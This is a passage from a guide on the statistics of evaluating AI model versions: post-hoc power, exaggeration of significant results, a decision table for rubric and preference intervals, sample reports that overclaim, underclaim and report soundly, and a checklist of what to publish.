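The conversion from p-value to observed power is the same for 40 items and for 40,000. Observed power is therefore always low when a result is clearly non-significant, so a team can't use it to tell whether the evaluation was too small or the change made no difference.

Hoenig and Heisey also warn against treating the minimum detectable difference as an upper limit on the true effect. In the running example, the minimum detectable difference with 40 items is 0.23. If the observed delta had been 0.15, the result would still have been non-significant, but the 95% interval would have reached 0.32. A team that reasoned "we would have detected 0.23, so the gain must be smaller" would be wrongly ruling out gains between 0.23 and 0.32.

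Power calculated after the evaluation can still be useful if the effect size doesn't come from the evaluation's own results, a distinction that *The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026) defends. For example, the team can report that with 40 items, it had only about a 44% chance of detecting its target gain of 0.15. This figure describes the design, and the interval is still the better guide to which gains remain plausible.

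### Why significant results from small samples are too large

In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call the exaggeration in significant results a type M (magnitude) error. They measure it with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect.

If the true gain in the running example is 0.075, statistically significant deltas from 40 items would average about 0.21 in size, 2.7 times the true gain. With the 386 items needed for 80% power, they would average about 0.084, or 1.12 times the true gain.

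Gelman and Carlin apply the idea to a study that found very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters than other parents. Earlier research on birth ratios suggested a true difference of well under one point. Even if it were a full point, statistically significant results from a study of that size would be eight times too large on average, and 19% of them would point in the wrong direction.

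*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these measures have fewer uses than many researchers think and that other statistics are preferable, including the critical effect size. This is the smallest estimate that would be significant (about 0.17 in the running example), and a team can report it without guessing the true gain.

The exaggeration comes from selecting which results to report, so it does not affect a delta that the team would have reported whatever its value. Choosing the best of several versions also inflates the winner's score. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that the winning score on a language model leaderboard was 0.9 percentage points too high for this reason.

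### From the results to a claim

The table below combines the rubric interval, the preference interval and the ceiling check. A rubric interval counts as "gain excluded" if its upper end is below the smallest worthwhile gain, even if the whole interval is above zero. Otherwise it is "above zero" if the whole interval is positive, and "unresolved" if it includes zero. The scale has room if improved answers score higher on the rubric and few enough answers are already at the maximum that a worthwhile gain could show. Using 95% intervals throughout is simple and slightly stricter than an equivalence test requires.

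| Rubric interval | Preference interval | Room on the scale? | What the team may claim | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | Above 50% | Yes | Higher scores and a preference for the new version | Compare the gain with its cost and test for serious failures |
| Above zero | Above 50% | No | The same, with a delta that may understate the gain | Use harder items if the size of the gain matters |
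| Above zero | Includes 50% | Yes | Higher scores, but no established preference | Check that the rubric doesn't favour the new version, then add comparisons |
| Above zero | Includes 50% | No | Higher scores, with the size of the gain uncertain | Add comparisons and harder items |
| Unresolved | Above 50% | Yes | A preference, but no established change in score | Check length and order effects, then add items |
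| Unresolved | Above 50% | No | A preference that the rubric may be unable to reflect | Check length and order effects, then repair the rubric |
| Unresolved | Includes 50% | Yes | No conclusion about a gain | Add items, using a sample size calculation |
| Unresolved | Includes 50% | No | No conclusion about a gain | Repair the rubric before adding items |
| Gain excluded | Above 50% | Yes | No worthwhile gain on these criteria, but a preference | Look for a missing criterion or a bias in the judge |
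| Gain excluded | Above 50% | No | Similar scores, but a preference | Check for bias, then repair the rubric |
| Gain excluded | Includes 50% | Yes | No worthwhile gain on these criteria | Keep the cheaper version unless an uncovered quality matters |
| Gain excluded | Includes 50% | No | Similar scores near the maximum | Check whether the task is solved, or use harder items |

If the whole rubric interval is below zero, or the whole preference interval is below 50%, the team should report a loss on that measure and look for its cause before releasing the new version.

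In the running example, the rubric interval is unresolved, the preference interval just includes 50%, and 65% of the old answers received the maximum score. The team should therefore fix the rubric before it pays for hundreds more items.

### Three reports of the same evaluation

An overclaiming report might read:

> The new version produces better answers. It raised the average rubric score, and the judge preferred it on 65% of prompts.

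Both numbers are correct, but neither establishes an improvement. The report leaves out the uncertainty and presents one judge's preference as a fact about quality.

An underclaiming report might read:

> The change had no effect. Rubric scores did not differ significantly (p = .37), so the team should keep the old version.

This turns a lack of evidence into evidence of no effect. It also ignores the crowded scale and the preferences.

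A sound report takes more space:

> On 40 prompts, the mean rubric score was 4.60 for the old version and 4.675 for the new one, a difference of 0.075 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.24). Seven scores rose, four fell and 29 stayed the same. The data do not establish a gain, but the interval includes gains above 0.15, the smallest that would justify the extra cost. It excludes an average loss of more than 0.1 points. Because 26 of the old answers already had the top score, the rubric may understate an improvement. In direct comparisons, the judge chose the new version on 26 of 40 prompts (65%, 95% interval 50% to 78%, p = .08), which does not establish a preference. The next evaluation will use a revised rubric and new prompts.

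The sentence about losses is fair only if the team set the 0.1 margin before grading. If it chose the margin afterwards, it should give the interval and let readers judge. The team also makes no claim in its report about reasoning or trustworthiness, because it did not test either directly.

### What to publish

Reporting standards for AI evaluations are still loose. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, notes that only 16% of 445 papers on AI benchmarks ran any statistical test. A reader needs the following details to check a near-zero result:

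- **Items:** how many there were, where they came from, which ones the team excluded and why, and whether they came in groups. Where privacy allows, the team should publish both versions' answers and scores for every item. None of the 16 compression claims that Singh checked came with item-level results for the tasks in question.
- **Repeats:** how many answers each version gave per item, how many times the judge graded each answer, and how the team combined the results.
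- **Judge:** the exact model version, settings and grading prompt, or the expertise of the human judges. This includes any software that reads the final answer or score. In one of Singh's tests, changing only that software moved a model's accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%.
- **Score distribution:** the number of answers at each level for each version, the number of items on which both got the maximum, and the number that rose, fell or stayed the same.
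- **Interval:** the method, the confidence level and the sources of noise it covers, together with any margin and the date the team set it. Error bars need a label. Arawjo points out that developers often plot one standard error on either side, which covers the true value only about 68% of the time, although readers tend to treat the bars as nearly certain.
- **Ties:** wins, losses and ties as separate counts, and the rule for including ties in the win rate.
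- **Order handling:** whether the judge saw each pair in both orders or in a random order, and how often its verdict changed when the order did.
- **Criteria tested:** every criterion and comparison, including those that showed nothing, with any correction for multiple tests. The team should also say how often it looked at the results before the end. Vadnere and Lonarkar report five such checks, and the effect that looked strongest at several of the early ones did not hold up in the full sample.
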